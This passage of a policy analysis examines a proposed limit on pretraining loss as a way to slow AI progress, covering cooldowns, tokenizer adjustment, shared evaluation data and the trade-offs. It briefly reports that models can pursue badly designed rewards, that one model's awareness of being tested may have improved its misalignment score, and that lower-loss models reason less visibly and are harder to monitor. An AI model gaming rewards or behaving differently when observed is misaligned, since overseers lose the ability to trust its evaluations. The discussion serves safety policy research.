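The loss measured after a cooldown is a better basis for a limit than the loss before it, because the cooldown is a short final stage that takes little compute. A rule based on whatever checkpoint the developer reports would also treat similar models differently, since a model without a cooldown can perform just as well after fine-tuning as one with it. The rule should therefore prescribe a standard cooldown, including its shape, final learning rate, text and minimum number of steps. The developer or an auditor would apply it to a copy of the latest checkpoint.

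Cooldown branches need not be run often. If the gap between raw and cooled loss is never more than 5.4%, a run with a raw loss above 0.74 can't have a cooled loss below 0.70. Branches would be necessary only once the raw loss falls below 0.74, or somewhat earlier to allow for larger gaps in larger models. Between branches, developers could check the loss of an average of saved checkpoints, which takes little compute. If that loss is below 0.70, the run has crossed the limit and no cooldown is needed to prove it. For the same reason, the limit should apply to the lowest of the raw, averaged and cooled losses.

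The rule also has to state what happens when a branch crosses the limit. Deleting the branch changes little, because anyone with the raw checkpoint can repeat the cooldown. The limit would have to apply to the raw checkpoint as well.

**Tokenizer.** Loss per token depends on how many tokens the text contains. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a passage of 4,000 bytes, with a total loss of 800 nats. One tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The losses are 0.80 and 0.64 per token, so only the second model is over a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the length of the text removes the difference:

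bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

Both models get 0.289. Several OpenAI employees replied to the proposal's critics that such an adjustment is not hard, and the calculation supports this, provided that everyone agrees on the adjustment beforehand.

OpenAI is unlikely to give its competitors a sample of its own code, so comparing models across developers would require a different dataset. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared one. Its text should be newer than every model's training data, as it was in Ivanov's measurements, and developers should not be able to train on it. The dataset should also cover several kinds of text in an agreed format, since even a space at the end of each passage changed Marin's losses.

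The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the average loss varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean over 400 files has a standard error of 0.015, which is about one month's change at OpenAI's recent trend. Comparisons between models on the same files are more accurate, because a difficult file is difficult for all of them. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.05 across files, the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.0025. A limit on one fixed dataset can rely on this higher accuracy. When the dataset is replaced, auditors should measure several existing models on both versions and use the results to convert the limit to the new one.

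Pretraining often has several stages, so a rule that limits loss must state which stage's final checkpoint to measure. A measurement taken before mid-training misses any improvement from the better text used in that stage, and fine-tuning distorts one taken after post-training. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, developers under a limit might also move some next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. The rule could address this by covering all next-token training, whatever the developer calls the stage. Models trained for a different objective, such as restoring masked text, would need a separate measure.

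### Arguments for and against a limit

Limits on loss have a clear advantage over limits on compute, because better training methods have reduced the compute a given ability requires. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, including models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a much better indicator of capability than training compute. Loss is also available before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do.

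In an analysis for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. They worry that companies could manipulate the measure. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. A standard cooldown would be a natural part of such an audit. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice flagrant manipulation and that the standard could improve over time.

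Larsen and colleagues also worry about methods that companies discover during the pause but don't use. If research continued at the pace that produced OpenAI's recent trend, about 0.08 of unused progress would build up during six months under a limit. A company that later broke the limit, or stole the methods, could then catch up quickly. But they note that almost all proposals for slowing down have some version of this problem, and that a delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research on better training methods.

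How much a limit would slow progress depends on what post-training can achieve alone. Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula of the form

capability index = constant − b × loss + c × release date

Loss here means the base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, which means that models still improved by that much when their base models had the same loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would remain under a limit on loss.

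If some of the base models were annealed less fully than others, their losses would be noisy measures of what pretraining had achieved. The formula would then give too little weight to loss and too much to the release date, and the true share would be below 52%. This error is probably small, since the formula explained 90% of the variation. Companies' response to a limit could easily matter more, because they would put more effort into post-training and progress there might speed up. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

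Kaplan considers this shift towards reinforcement learning dangerous in itself. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one can lead a model to pursue scores in unwanted ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence from Anthropic that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. In an automated audit of four models from the same round of post-training, those with stronger base models behaved better. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models are weak evidence, though, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

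However, OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used for monitoring to improve along with pretraining. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

He therefore proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the capabilities of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could ask for the learning rate at each checkpoint and have a branch annealed before they accept a low score.
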